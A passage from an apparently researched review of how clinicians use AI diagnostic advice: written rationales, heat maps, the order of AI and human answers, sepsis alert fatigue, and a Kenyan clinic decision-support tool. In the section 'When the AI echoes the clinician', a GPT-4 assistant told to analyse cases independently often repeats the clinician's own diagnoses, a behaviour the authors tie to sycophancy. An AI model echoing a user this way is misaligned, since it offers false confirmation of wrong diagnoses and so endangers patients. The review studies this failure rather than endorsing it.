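That account is plausible, but this experiment is a weak test of it because the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong. Bad advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a correct diagnosis. A doctor who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has relied on bad advice, but her accuracy on that case stays at zero. Each physician saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions. If they were as accurate on those cases as on the rest, all 153 together would have had only about 44 correct diagnoses for bad advice to replace, or about 11 for each type of display.

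The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but even with its help, their first diagnosis was right in only 33%. So in more than half of the cases where the AI was right, they did not list its answer first, although they often listed it second or third. People who hesitate to follow any advice will avoid some bad advice even if they cannot tell it from good advice.

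Xu and colleagues gave 320 medical students the same task as physicians to compare levels of training. They called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only on cases where the AI was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0).

This label, too, doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time without help has about a 74% chance of getting all 2.5 wrong-advice cases wrong, and so being labeled deferential, without even looking at the AI. Students who know less dermatology will get this label more often than physicians, even if they trust the AI no more than physicians do.

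Written rationales did improve how well the physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales. A doctor who is less confident when she is wrong is more likely to order a biopsy or ask a colleague in those cases, so this improvement could protect patients even if her first answer is no better.

The improvement held when the AI was wrong, while the other explanations made calibration worse in those cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that the physicians' caution towards language models made them think harder. But the main comparison is with no AI, and when almost everyone is wrong, accuracy varies too little for confidence to track it. Only about 38 physicians saw each display. In the lay experiment, by contrast, rationales made calibration worse when the AI was wrong.

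### Text beside a heat map

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text with pictures more directly, using chest X-rays. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. For each image the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The AI was right 70% of the time.

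Every participant judged 20 images in each of four conditions: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heat map, a written explanation, or both. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI, but the suggestions all came from the same classifier. A language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations after receiving the classifier's answer.

Averaged over all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions, but it did differ when the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants given text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those given heat maps and 7.3 points less accurate than those given both. With text alone, participants also took longer over each image (42.8 seconds, compared with 36.0 with no explanation), so they did not accept the text simply because it saved them time.

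Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, which is different from whether it was faithful. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, giving four combinations.

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | Revealing: its mistakes expose the error | Misleading: true details support a false answer |
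| **AI right** | Confusing: its mistakes cast doubt on a true answer | Convincing: true details support a true answer |

An explanation helps when its quality matches the quality of the answer, so that a correct answer comes with a good explanation or a wrong answer with a poor one. In these cases, participants who saw text and a heat map together were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the quality did not match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

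The quality of the explanation mattered less when participants saw text alone. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, participants with text did 6.6 points better than those with heat maps, because they accepted the answer anyway. The same tendency hurt them when the AI was wrong. They were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong answer when it came with a comparatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

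A misleading rationale might correctly describe haziness in both lungs but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is fluid from heart failure. Because the description is accurate, a clinician can find the mistake only by working out the diagnosis herself.

Better language models could make this more common. If a newer model describes images more accurately but still sometimes reaches the wrong diagnosis, more of its wrong diagnoses will come with accurate details and without the factual errors that showed the diagnosis was wrong in the revealing cases.

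Adding a heat map to the text removed much of the overreliance, possibly because the two can disagree. If the text describes the left lower lung and the heat map highlights the right, the reader has a reason to look again. However, Kayser and colleagues made many comparisons, and several of the differences were only just significant, so the benefit of combining text with a heat map needs to be replicated.

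About 78% of participants ranked the AI with text explanations alone first or second out of four, even though the text had misled participants. Participants also judged the AI with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Planted errors

The errors in these three experiments came from the models. In two other trials, researchers wrote the errors deliberately, which let them control what was wrong but may have made the errors more or less convincing than natural ones.

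Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 medical students who had not begun their main clinical rotations. According to EndoAI (2026), each student answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of the students got no explanation, a third got correct ones and a third got misleading ones. The explanations were similar in length and format, and the misleading ones often used accurate premises to support a false conclusion.

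Students answered 21% of the licensing-exam questions correctly without explanations and 23% with correct explanations, a difference that was not significant. Misleading explanations significantly lowered their accuracy. The questions were evidently far too hard for these students, since such questions usually have about five options and guessing alone would score about 20%.

A misleading explanation can lower even a guessing student's score, because it steers her from a random choice to a particular wrong one. It is harder to understand why correct explanations barely helped. If each one had led clearly to the right option and the students had believed it, they would have scored close to 100%. Either the correct explanations did not make the answer clear or the students did not accept them, and if they did not, it is odd that they accepted the misleading ones. Teng and colleagues present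 the asymmetry as a danger of AI misinformation. It is good evidence that plausible errors can mislead novices, but poor evidence about how much correct explanations would help people who could follow the questions.

The other trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, involved 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. One group's suggestions were free of errors, while the researchers had inserted clinically significant mistakes into the other group's. The second group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

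About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. The rest could not be misled by it, so the average probably understates the harm to those who read the flawed advice. The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to errors in fluent text. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also cannot show whether the text did more harm than a wrong answer without an explanation would have done. Like the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, it lacks an unaided baseline.

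Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of explanations. In their experiment, 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 when it was wrong. Another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, gives these figures as 4.3 and 4.6. Weighted by how often the AI was right, the average gain is about 3.3 points in the first version and 1.9 in the second. The effects have the same direction in both versions, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on their exact sizes.

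The students showed the same pattern that Xu and colleagues found in lay people, with a higher average but more errors when the advice was wrong. Khanna and colleagues also estimated that the students treated the AI with explanations as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. They argue that the explanations were equally persuasive whether the recommendation was good or bad, so the students could not use them to tell which it was.

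### Fluency as a cause of overreliance

A common explanation for these results is that language models write well, and people may mistake ease of reading for a sign that the content is true.

Xu and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. A rationale connects a mole's features to a conclusion, so the reader feels she understands the diagnosis and stops looking. Naming a feature may also change what she sees. Once she has read "irregular border", an edge she would have called normal may look irregular.

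Some evidence suggests that written explanations can persuade people even when experts consider them poor. When the AI was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, lay people's accuracy was 11.7 points higher with text than with heat maps and 9.2 points higher than with similar cases. Kayser and colleagues found that doctors and students also accepted correct answers more readily with a poor text than with a poor heat map.

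But Sánchez points out that none of the studies in his review directly tested whether fluency increases automation bias, and neither did the experiments described here. A direct test would keep the facts of a rationale the same and vary only the wording, from polished prose to rough notes. Comparing text with a heat map doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because the two also differ in the information they give. "Haziness at the base of the left lung, probably fluid" gives a reader much more information than a patch of colour, so she might follow it for its content rather than its fluency.

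Written explanations seem able to cause overreliance even without a confident tone. Kayser and colleagues' model had learned from routine radiology reports, including how radiologists express doubt, and its text still had this effect.

Length and polish are not enough to make an explanation persuasive either. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the step-by-step rationales were three times as long as the standard outputs, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with both. Fluency alone probably does not explain why the ranked lists were so persuasive, since the same model wrote all three types of output.

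### Expertise, task or model accuracy

Researchers measured the effect of wrong advice in different ways, so the figures in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Readers | AI accuracy | Effect of the written rationale when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | 83% | 6.5 points less accurate than with the basic output |
| Medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | 73% | 4.6 or 4.9 points less accurate with explanations |
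| Students and doctors who were not radiologists (Kayser and colleagues) | 70% | 6.2 points less accurate than with heat maps |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | 79% | No clear change in accuracy from their unaided diagnoses |
| Radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | 75% to 80% | Followed the wrong diagnosis about as often as with the standard output |

Expertise is the obvious explanation. The people with the least training lost the most, and practising physicians and radiologists lost little.

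The trial of 44 physicians does not fit, since they had medical degrees and still did worse with flawed advice. A rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, does not fit either. Students with a language model were more accurate than both students without one and the model alone, so they must have corrected more of the model's errors than they introduced themselves. The trial does not show whether the model's written reasons helped, but it does show that novices can sometimes outperform the model they are using, which Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists did not do.

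Expertise made little difference among those radiologists. On cases from their own specialty, they gained 13.0 points over the control group with step-by-step rationales and 7.9 with the standard output, much like the sample as a whole. The pattern was similar for those with more and less than 12 years' experience.

The form of the answer may matter as much as the reader's expertise. Lay people in the skin experiment chose between two labels, and participants in the X-ray study said whether the AI's suggested finding was there. In both tasks, people who would have answered correctly could easily become wrong by agreeing with a wrong suggestion. The physicians and radiologists who seemed resilient had to type a diagnosis out of hundreds of possibilities. If a case was too hard for them, they would be wrong with or without the AI, so a harmful rationale would not lower their accuracy. Because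 the more expert groups also had the open-ended tasks, these studies cannot separate the effects of expertise and answer format.

Model accuracy does not account for the differences in the table. The models were right between 70% and 83% of the time, and the lay people who lost the most had the most accurate model. Within a single study, though, accuracy can matter a great deal. For the radiologists, one extra correct case produced more than half of the apparent benefit of the rationales.

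A tool's accuracy may affect how well physicians resist its wrong suggestions. Xu and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians used tools of different quality. A tool with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap in the physicians' accuracy between patients with light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. Xu and colleagues think that physicians may accept more wrong suggestions as a tool gets worse, especially in cases they find difficult. In their own experiment, physicians also deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer and rationale before making a judgment.

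To find out whether written reasons help experts catch errors, researchers would have to show the same wrong diagnoses to the same kind of expert with and without the reasons, using cases that many of them could solve alone. They would also need far more decisions about wrong diagnoses than these experiments had. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step group made 92 such decisions. If radiologists follow 30% of wrong diagnoses without reasons, a trial would need about 1,250 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25% with reasons, and more if answers from the same reader tend to be alike.

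## Whether the AI's answer comes before or after the clinician's own

Xu told Zewe that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind. If so, the timing of the advice matters, because a doctor who reads the AI's answer and rationale before thinking about the case has no diagnosis of her own to check them against.

### The possible orders

In the strictest form of AI-first work, the clinician sees the AI's answer before she looks at the case, as when a scan arrives in a radiologist's queue already labelled "possible bleed". In side-by-side reading, she sees the image and the AI's answer together and makes a single decision. Researchers often call this AI-first too, because she sees the AI's answer before giving her own. In human-first work, she records her own answer, then sees the AI's and can change her mind.

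A tool can also check a finished decision and show a warning only if it finds a possible mistake, as an error-checking tool in Kenyan clinics does. This interrupts the clinician least. But if the tool misses her mistake, she may take the lack of a warning as confirmation.

### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgment close to the first information one receives. If the words "pneumonia, 80%" appear as an X-ray opens, a radiologist may start from pneumonia, look for reasons to move away from it, and stop looking too soon. A referral note or her own first impression can have the same effect.

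Recording a first judgment before seeing the AI's answer should weaken the AI's influence on the clinician. She has to examine the evidence without the answer directing her attention, and if the AI then disagrees, she can see that there is a conflict to resolve. If she had seen its answer first, she might never have thought of another diagnosis.

The drawback of answering first is that the clinician can anchor on her own answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites research on why people are slow to reverse a decision. They have already put effort into it, they tend to look for evidence that confirms it, and they regret a reversal more than a decision they stuck to, even when reversing improved the result. Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. A clinician who answers first is therefore likely to reject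 more of the AI's answers, both wrong and right.

### Veterinary radiologists

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. It gave no heat map or other explanation, so the study concerns only timing. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output beside the image, while the other eight recorded their own findings before revealing the output and could then revise them.

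| | Side-by-side | Human-first | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% | p = 0.04 |
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% | p = 0.07 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% | Not significant |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% | None given |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% | None given |

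The radiologists who committed to an answer first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the researchers tested agreement only for a difference in the expected direction and counted anything below 0.1 as significant. Neither result would be likely to pass the usual two-sided test at 0.05. The results that are split by whether the AI was right cover only findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, and the differences are about as large as their margins of error.

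The best evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% line. The AI was almost equally confident about a finding at 58% and one at 62%, but only the second got a red triangle. Side-by-side readers reported 20% of the findings just below the line and 48% of those just above it, while human-first readers reported 25% and 40%. In a statistical model of all the findings, the reporting rate jumped at the line by 24 points for the side-by-side group and 11 for the human-first group, a significant difference.

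The triangle cannot explain most of the human-first group's jump, because these radiologists recorded their answers before seeing it and rarely changed them. Most of that jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the line. That leaves about 13 points as a rough estimate of the effect on the other group of seeing the triangle from the start.

The human-first radiologists revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. They found its advice useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% in the side-by-side group, though this difference was not significant. Recording a first answer did not slow them down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image.

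Anchoring seemed to depend on how urgent the finding was. When the AI flagged a finding that would need immediate care, the two groups reported it about equally often (67% side-by-side and 65% human-first). For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the urgent findings, but they made this comparison only after seeing the main results.

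The radiologists also said when they would want a colleague's opinion, which is another way to catch a mistake. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, side-by-side readers wanted a second opinion 11% of the time and human-first readers 6%. For urgent findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Perhaps a radiologist who has already committed to an answer is less troubled when the AI disagrees. But Fogliato and colleagues give no significance test for these differences, some participants never asked for a second opinion, and the standard errors are large enough for chance to explain the gaps.

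### Physicians and lay people judging skin images

Xu and colleagues also varied the order in their two skin experiments, which, unlike the veterinary study, included explanations. Every participant judged each image twice. The human-first groups judged it alone and then with the AI. The AI-first groups judged it with the AI and then again with the AI's output hidden, so that all groups made the same number of decisions.

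The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. Physicians scored 2.0 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 points lower to 9.1 higher. Lay people scored 0.5 points higher when they gave their own answer first, with an interval from 1.7 points lower to 2.6 higher.

In the AI-first groups, hiding the AI's output changed accuracy by only 0.2 points for lay people and 2.3 for physicians, and neither change was significant. Asking people to reconsider without the AI therefore does not seem to restore the judgment they would have made before seeing its output.

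Xu and colleagues also compared the share of deferential participants, those who were right only when the AI was right. Among physicians who saw written rationales, this share was 19.0 points higher when the AI's answer came first, the largest increase for any display. Only about 19 physicians saw rationales in each order, so the increase amounts to about four people. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced it to 12.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

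| Display | Adjusted rise in deferential physicians under AI-first (points) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic output | −0.2 | −17.3 to 16.8 | 0.98 |
| Heat map | +9.9 | −5.2 to 25.1 | 0.20 |
| Similar cases | +9.0 | −12.5 to 30.5 | 0.41 |
| Written rationale | +12.1 | −4.4 to 28.6 | 0.15 |

None of these increases was significant, and the increase with rationales was not significantly larger than the change with the basic output. The experiment therefore does not show that physicians defer more to the AI when they read a rationale first than when they read only an answer first.

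The evidence is somewhat stronger for lay people. None of the four displays produced a significant rise for them either, but the adjusted rise was between 7 and 10 points for each, which would be unlikely if order had no effect.

Xu and colleagues overstate their results for physicians when they call them "clear evidence" for asking clinicians to commit to a diagnosis first. Human-first participants could see the AI's output when they gave their final answer, but AI-first participants could not. Letting both groups see it at that point would better isolate the effect of order.

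### Physicians working with a custom GPT

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used written cases instead of images. The 70 participants were US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six cases drawn from real patients. For each case they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Physicians graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing where it came from.

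The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a clinician. It analysed the case, then produced a table comparing its analysis with the clinician's, with points of agreement and comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians could discuss the case with it before submitting their final answers. In the AI-first group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. In the human-first group, 43 clinicians wrote their own answers first, using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. Those answers also served as the baseline without AI.

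| Condition | Average score | Gain over conventional resources (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources | 75% | | |
| Human-first | 82% | +6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI-first | 85% | +9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |
| AI alone | 87% | | |

(The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it rounds the median of 89.5%.)

Both groups did significantly better with the AI than clinicians did with conventional resources. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points (interval 1.1 to 16).

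Some of that advantage may not be due to order. In 10% of the human-first cases, the AI did not produce the table comparing the two analyses. Six participants, all in the human-first group, also departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers.

Clinicians in the human-first group answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice, so we can count how often it helped and how often it did harm. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of the 146 cases and fell in 12. We can't do the same for the AI-first group, because those clinicians recorded no answer before seeing the advice.

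These physicians changed their answers far more readily than the veterinary radiologists did. Even the 14 in the human-first group who never discussed a case with the AI changed some of their answers after reading its output. The table may have helped by showing them each disagreement with a reason, but no group in the trial received the AI's answer without the table. The physicians also worked on open-ended cases, in which the AI could suggest something they had not considered.

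Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design for the gains, because Goh and colleagues had used the same cases and found no clear benefit from ordinary GPT-4. The AI alone performed about equally well in both trials. But 32% of participants in the Goh trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the Everett trial, so experience may account for part of the difference.

The trial does not report results separately for good and bad advice, so it cannot show which order is better for catching errors. It includes one example of a participant catching an error when the AI answered first. The AI had said that a patient had a fever, and the participant pointed out that 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) does not count as one.

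### When the AI echoes the clinician

The human-first order has another weakness when the AI is a language model. The clinicians in the human-first group pasted their own answers into the same message as the case. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers and analyse the case independently, but it did not always do so.

Everett and colleagues checked a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, and counted how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included everything the clinician had listed.

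| | AI-first | Human-first |
|---|---|---|
| All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list | 3% (1 of 29) | 48% (14 of 29) |
| Complete overlap in next steps | 24% (7 of 29) | 52% (15 of 29) |

The gap in diagnoses is too large to be chance, but the gap in next steps is of borderline statistical significance. Everett and colleagues planned this analysis only after the trial. They link the echoing to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Part of these models' training rewards responses that human raters prefer, and raters may prefer agreement.

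An AI that repeats a doctor's wrong diagnosis can falsely confirm it instead of checking it. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects a kidney infection and types that in with the case. If the AI then lists kidney infection among its suggestions, she may think an independent analysis has reached the same conclusion.

The 3% figure is harder to interpret. Clinicians in the AI-first group saw the AI's list of five diagnoses before writing down three of their own. If they had anchored strongly on that list, all three would often have come from it. The figure therefore does not support Everett and colleagues' suggestion that the AI is more persuasive when it goes first. A cleaner test of whether the AI echoes the clinician would give it the same case with and without the clinician's answers and compare the two outputs.

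The software can prevent echoing by sending the AI only the case and withholding the AI's analysis until the clinician has committed to an answer. An image classifier that receives only the image cannot echo the clinician.

### How the better order depends on accuracy

Suppose a clinician working alone would be right in 75 of 100 cases. When her own answer would differ from the AI's, she ends up with the AI's answer 30% of the time if she commits to her own first and 60% if she sees the AI's first. These rates are the same whether the AI is right or wrong. The table shows her results with a strong AI, right in 85 cases, and a weak one, right in 65.

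| Number of cases | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both would be right | 65 | 55 |
| Only the AI would be right | 20 | 10 |
| Only the clinician would be right | 10 | 20 |
| Both would be wrong | 5 | 15 |
| **Correct under human-first** | **78** | **72** |
| **Correct under AI-first** | **81** | **69** |

With the strong AI, of the ten cases that only she would get right, she answers seven correctly under human-first and four under AI-first. Of the 20 cases that only the AI would get right, she answers six correctly under human-first and 12 under AI-first. AI-first therefore produces three more correct answers overall, even though she accepts three more of the AI's errors. With the weak AI, human-first produces three more correct answers.

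In general:

accuracy under AI-first − accuracy under human-first = *d* × (*a* − *c*)

Here *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the clinician's accuracy alone, and *d* is how much more often she gives way when the AI's answer comes first. In the example, *d* is 0.3 and the accuracies differ by ten points, which produces the three-point difference. If she gives way equally often to right and wrong advice, showing the AI's answer first is better on average whenever the AI is more accurate than she is.

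In all the experiments described here, the AI was more accurate than the participants, so it is unsurprising that none found a significant advantage in overall accuracy for human-first. The experiments provide no direct evidence about tools that are less accurate than their users, where human-first should help most.

Under these assumptions, neither order is ideal. The clinician would do better to ignore the weak AI, getting 75 cases right, and to copy the strong one, getting 85. To do better than either always ignoring or always copying an AI, she has to adopt its answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. If she adopted the strong AI's answer in 60% of the conflicts where it was right and 10% of those where it was wrong, she would get 86 cases right.

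It is unclear whether either order makes clinicians better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. In the veterinary study, when the AI was right, human-first readers made about six mistakes per 100 clearer findings and side-by-side readers made about four. When the AI was wrong, human-first readers were right about 66 times per 100 and side-by-side readers about 62 times. Side-by-side reading thus seems to have prevented a third of the mistakes made when the AI was right, while losing only one in 16 of the correct answers given when it was wrong. That would favour side-by-side reading, but the margins of error are too wide to rely on this result.

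A hospital that installs a new tool may not know whether the tool is more accurate than its doctors on its patients. Having doctors give their diagnosis first can help it find out, because each case leaves a record of what the doctor thought before seeing the AI's answer. Once the final diagnoses are in, the hospital can check both answers against them and decide, for each type of case, whether the doctor or the AI should go first.

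## How the tools are fitted into live clinical work

Most of the experiments described so far gave a clinician one case, one piece of advice and time to think about both. In a working clinic, the advice may arrive while she is examining someone else, or after she has sent the patient to the pharmacy. An explanation can help her catch an error only if it reaches her in time and she stops to read it.

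### From the model to the clinician

Some event has to trigger the model. An image classifier may run whenever a new scan arrives, while a sepsis score may run on a timer. The Epic Sepsis Model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

The software then has to display the result, for example in the image viewer, in a list of patients or in a pop-up that blocks the screen. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues showed intensive-care staff a prototype with two parts (*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, 2026). The first listed the patients at risk of getting worse, with their vital signs. The second gave the three main factors behind one patient's prediction, so a nurse who used only the list would not see the explanation.

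A pop-up is hard to miss, but it breaks the clinician's concentration. A small symbol does not interrupt her, and she may overlook it.

Finally, the clinician acts on the output, dismisses it or ignores it, and the software may log her response. A click on "acknowledge" shows that she closed the pop-up, but she may not have read it. To learn whether explanations help, a hospital would need to record whether she opened the explanation, what she decided and what the patient turned out to have. Without the final diagnosis, an override that corrected the AI looks the same in the log as one that rejected good advice.

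### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. Poor models cause it, but so does low prevalence, because even a fairly good model can raise many more false alarms than correct ones when a condition is rare.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. Sepsis developed in 3.3% of them. The model flagged 62% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 87.6% of the others unflagged (its specificity). In 1,000 such stays:

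- 33 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags about 20 of them (33 × 0.62).
- 967 patients do not, and the model flags about 120 of them (967 × 0.124).

Staff therefore get about six false alarms for every patient with sepsis whom the model catches, and it misses another 13 patients with sepsis. In general, if *p* is the prevalence:

false alarms per true alarm = [(1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)] ÷ (*p* × sensitivity)

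With the same sensitivity and specificity, the burden depends heavily on how common the condition is.

| Prevalence | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 3.3% | 5.9 |
| 1% | 19.8 |

These figures count each stay once, but a patient's score can cross the threshold many times. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed the predictions hour by hour, only about 4% of alerts came within the eight hours before sepsis, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The model ran silently, so staff did not have to respond to these alerts. The hospitals used the general version, which might have performed better if tuned to their own patients.

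Wong and colleagues recommend temporarily silencing repeat alerts to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the model's ability to distinguish patients who would soon develop sepsis from the rest fell almost to chance. They suggest that an early false alarm can silence later alerts just as the patient is becoming ill. The harm may be smaller in practice, since a doctor who acted on the first alert might not need a second.

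A nurse who dismissed all 140 alerts in the example would be right six times out of seven. Ignoring alerts is partly a reasonable response to experience, but it means she also dismisses the correct ones.

In principle, an explanation could help her choose which alerts to pursue. If she found the listed reasons convincing for 80% of true alarms and 40% of false ones, she would follow up 16 true alarms and 48 false ones, or three false alarms for each true one instead of six. She would also dismiss four patients with sepsis. If the reasons looked equally convincing for true and false alarms, reading them would take time without helping her. Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray heat maps came close to that result at two of three locations.

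### Two sepsis systems

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour's delay in sepsis treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. This gives hospitals a reason to tolerate false alarms, but the alarms are useful only if staff still respond to them.

*Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, contrasts the results of two sepsis tools. The first version of Epic's tool missed two-thirds of cases in an independent test. A different system, TREWS, was studied at five hospitals where 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. When clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment for other differences (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

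The two results do not fairly compare the models, because the Epic test measured how often the alerts were right, while the TREWS study related deaths to how quickly clinicians responded. The TREWS study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, and they may have done so more often on well-staffed wards or for patients with obvious sepsis who would have received fast treatment anyway. Its result is consistent with alerts helping only when someone acts on them, but it does not show how the patients would have fared without the system.

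The second version of Epic's sepsis model raises fewer false alarms than the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two in 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, using thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one, so the new version still raised roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one. In the cases it caught, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests that suggested they suspected sepsis.

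The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four health systems. A patient with a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at two of them but not the other two, so a clinician who moved between systems could easily misread the number. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### AI Consult

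AI Consult is meant to avoid alert fatigue by interrupting clinicians only for serious concerns. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses it to support its clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe its design and first large test in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

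AI Consult checks the clinician's own answer, whereas most diagnostic tools offer one for her to check. When she finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, and moves to another, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

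- **Green:** no concerns. A tick appears.
- **Yellow:** moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- **Red:** a safety-critical concern. A pop-up appears, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing.

She can leave her entry unchanged even after a red alert. If she changes it, the model checks it again.

Clinicians had to press a button to get advice from the first version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic. In early tests, the model ran when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then she had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward.

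Penda also relaxed the criteria for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, because the tool required more detail than clinicians could realistically record, but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. Another early version showed nothing when the model found no problem, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Showing a green tick in these cases ended the waiting.

When many clinicians began using the tool at once, its responses slowed, and engineers had to cut the average delay to under three seconds. Penda preferred GPT-4o to reasoning models that might have handled hard cases better but were slower, because late advice was less likely to change a decision.

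### What made clinicians respond

Penda gave the new version to half its clinicians from January to April 2025. For the other half, it ran silently, so Korom and colleagues could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check in at least one category was still red. At first, the share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so those who could see them were resolving barely more of the problems.

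Penda then chose respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others and share examples of alerts that had improved care. Managers showed clinicians how their "left in red" rates compared with their peers'. They also asked clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been entering medications after patients had collected them. The "left in red" rate fell to about 20% in the group with alerts and stayed near 40% in the group without them. The least responsive tenth of clinicians improved for a while and then got worse again.

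The rate measures adherence, so it also improves when clinicians give in to a wrong alert. Penda had reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, which made the target reasonable. With a less accurate model, the same coaching and rankings could train clinicians to follow incorrect alerts.

An infant's death during the first month shows why logging matters. AI Consult had issued several red alerts about the infant's low oxygen levels, recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage, red alerts did not appear reliably and the system did not record acknowledgements, so nobody could tell whether the clinician had seen them.

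### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their paper add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly sampled visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult.

| Type of error | Reduction in the main period (95% confidence interval) | Visits per error avoided | Reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
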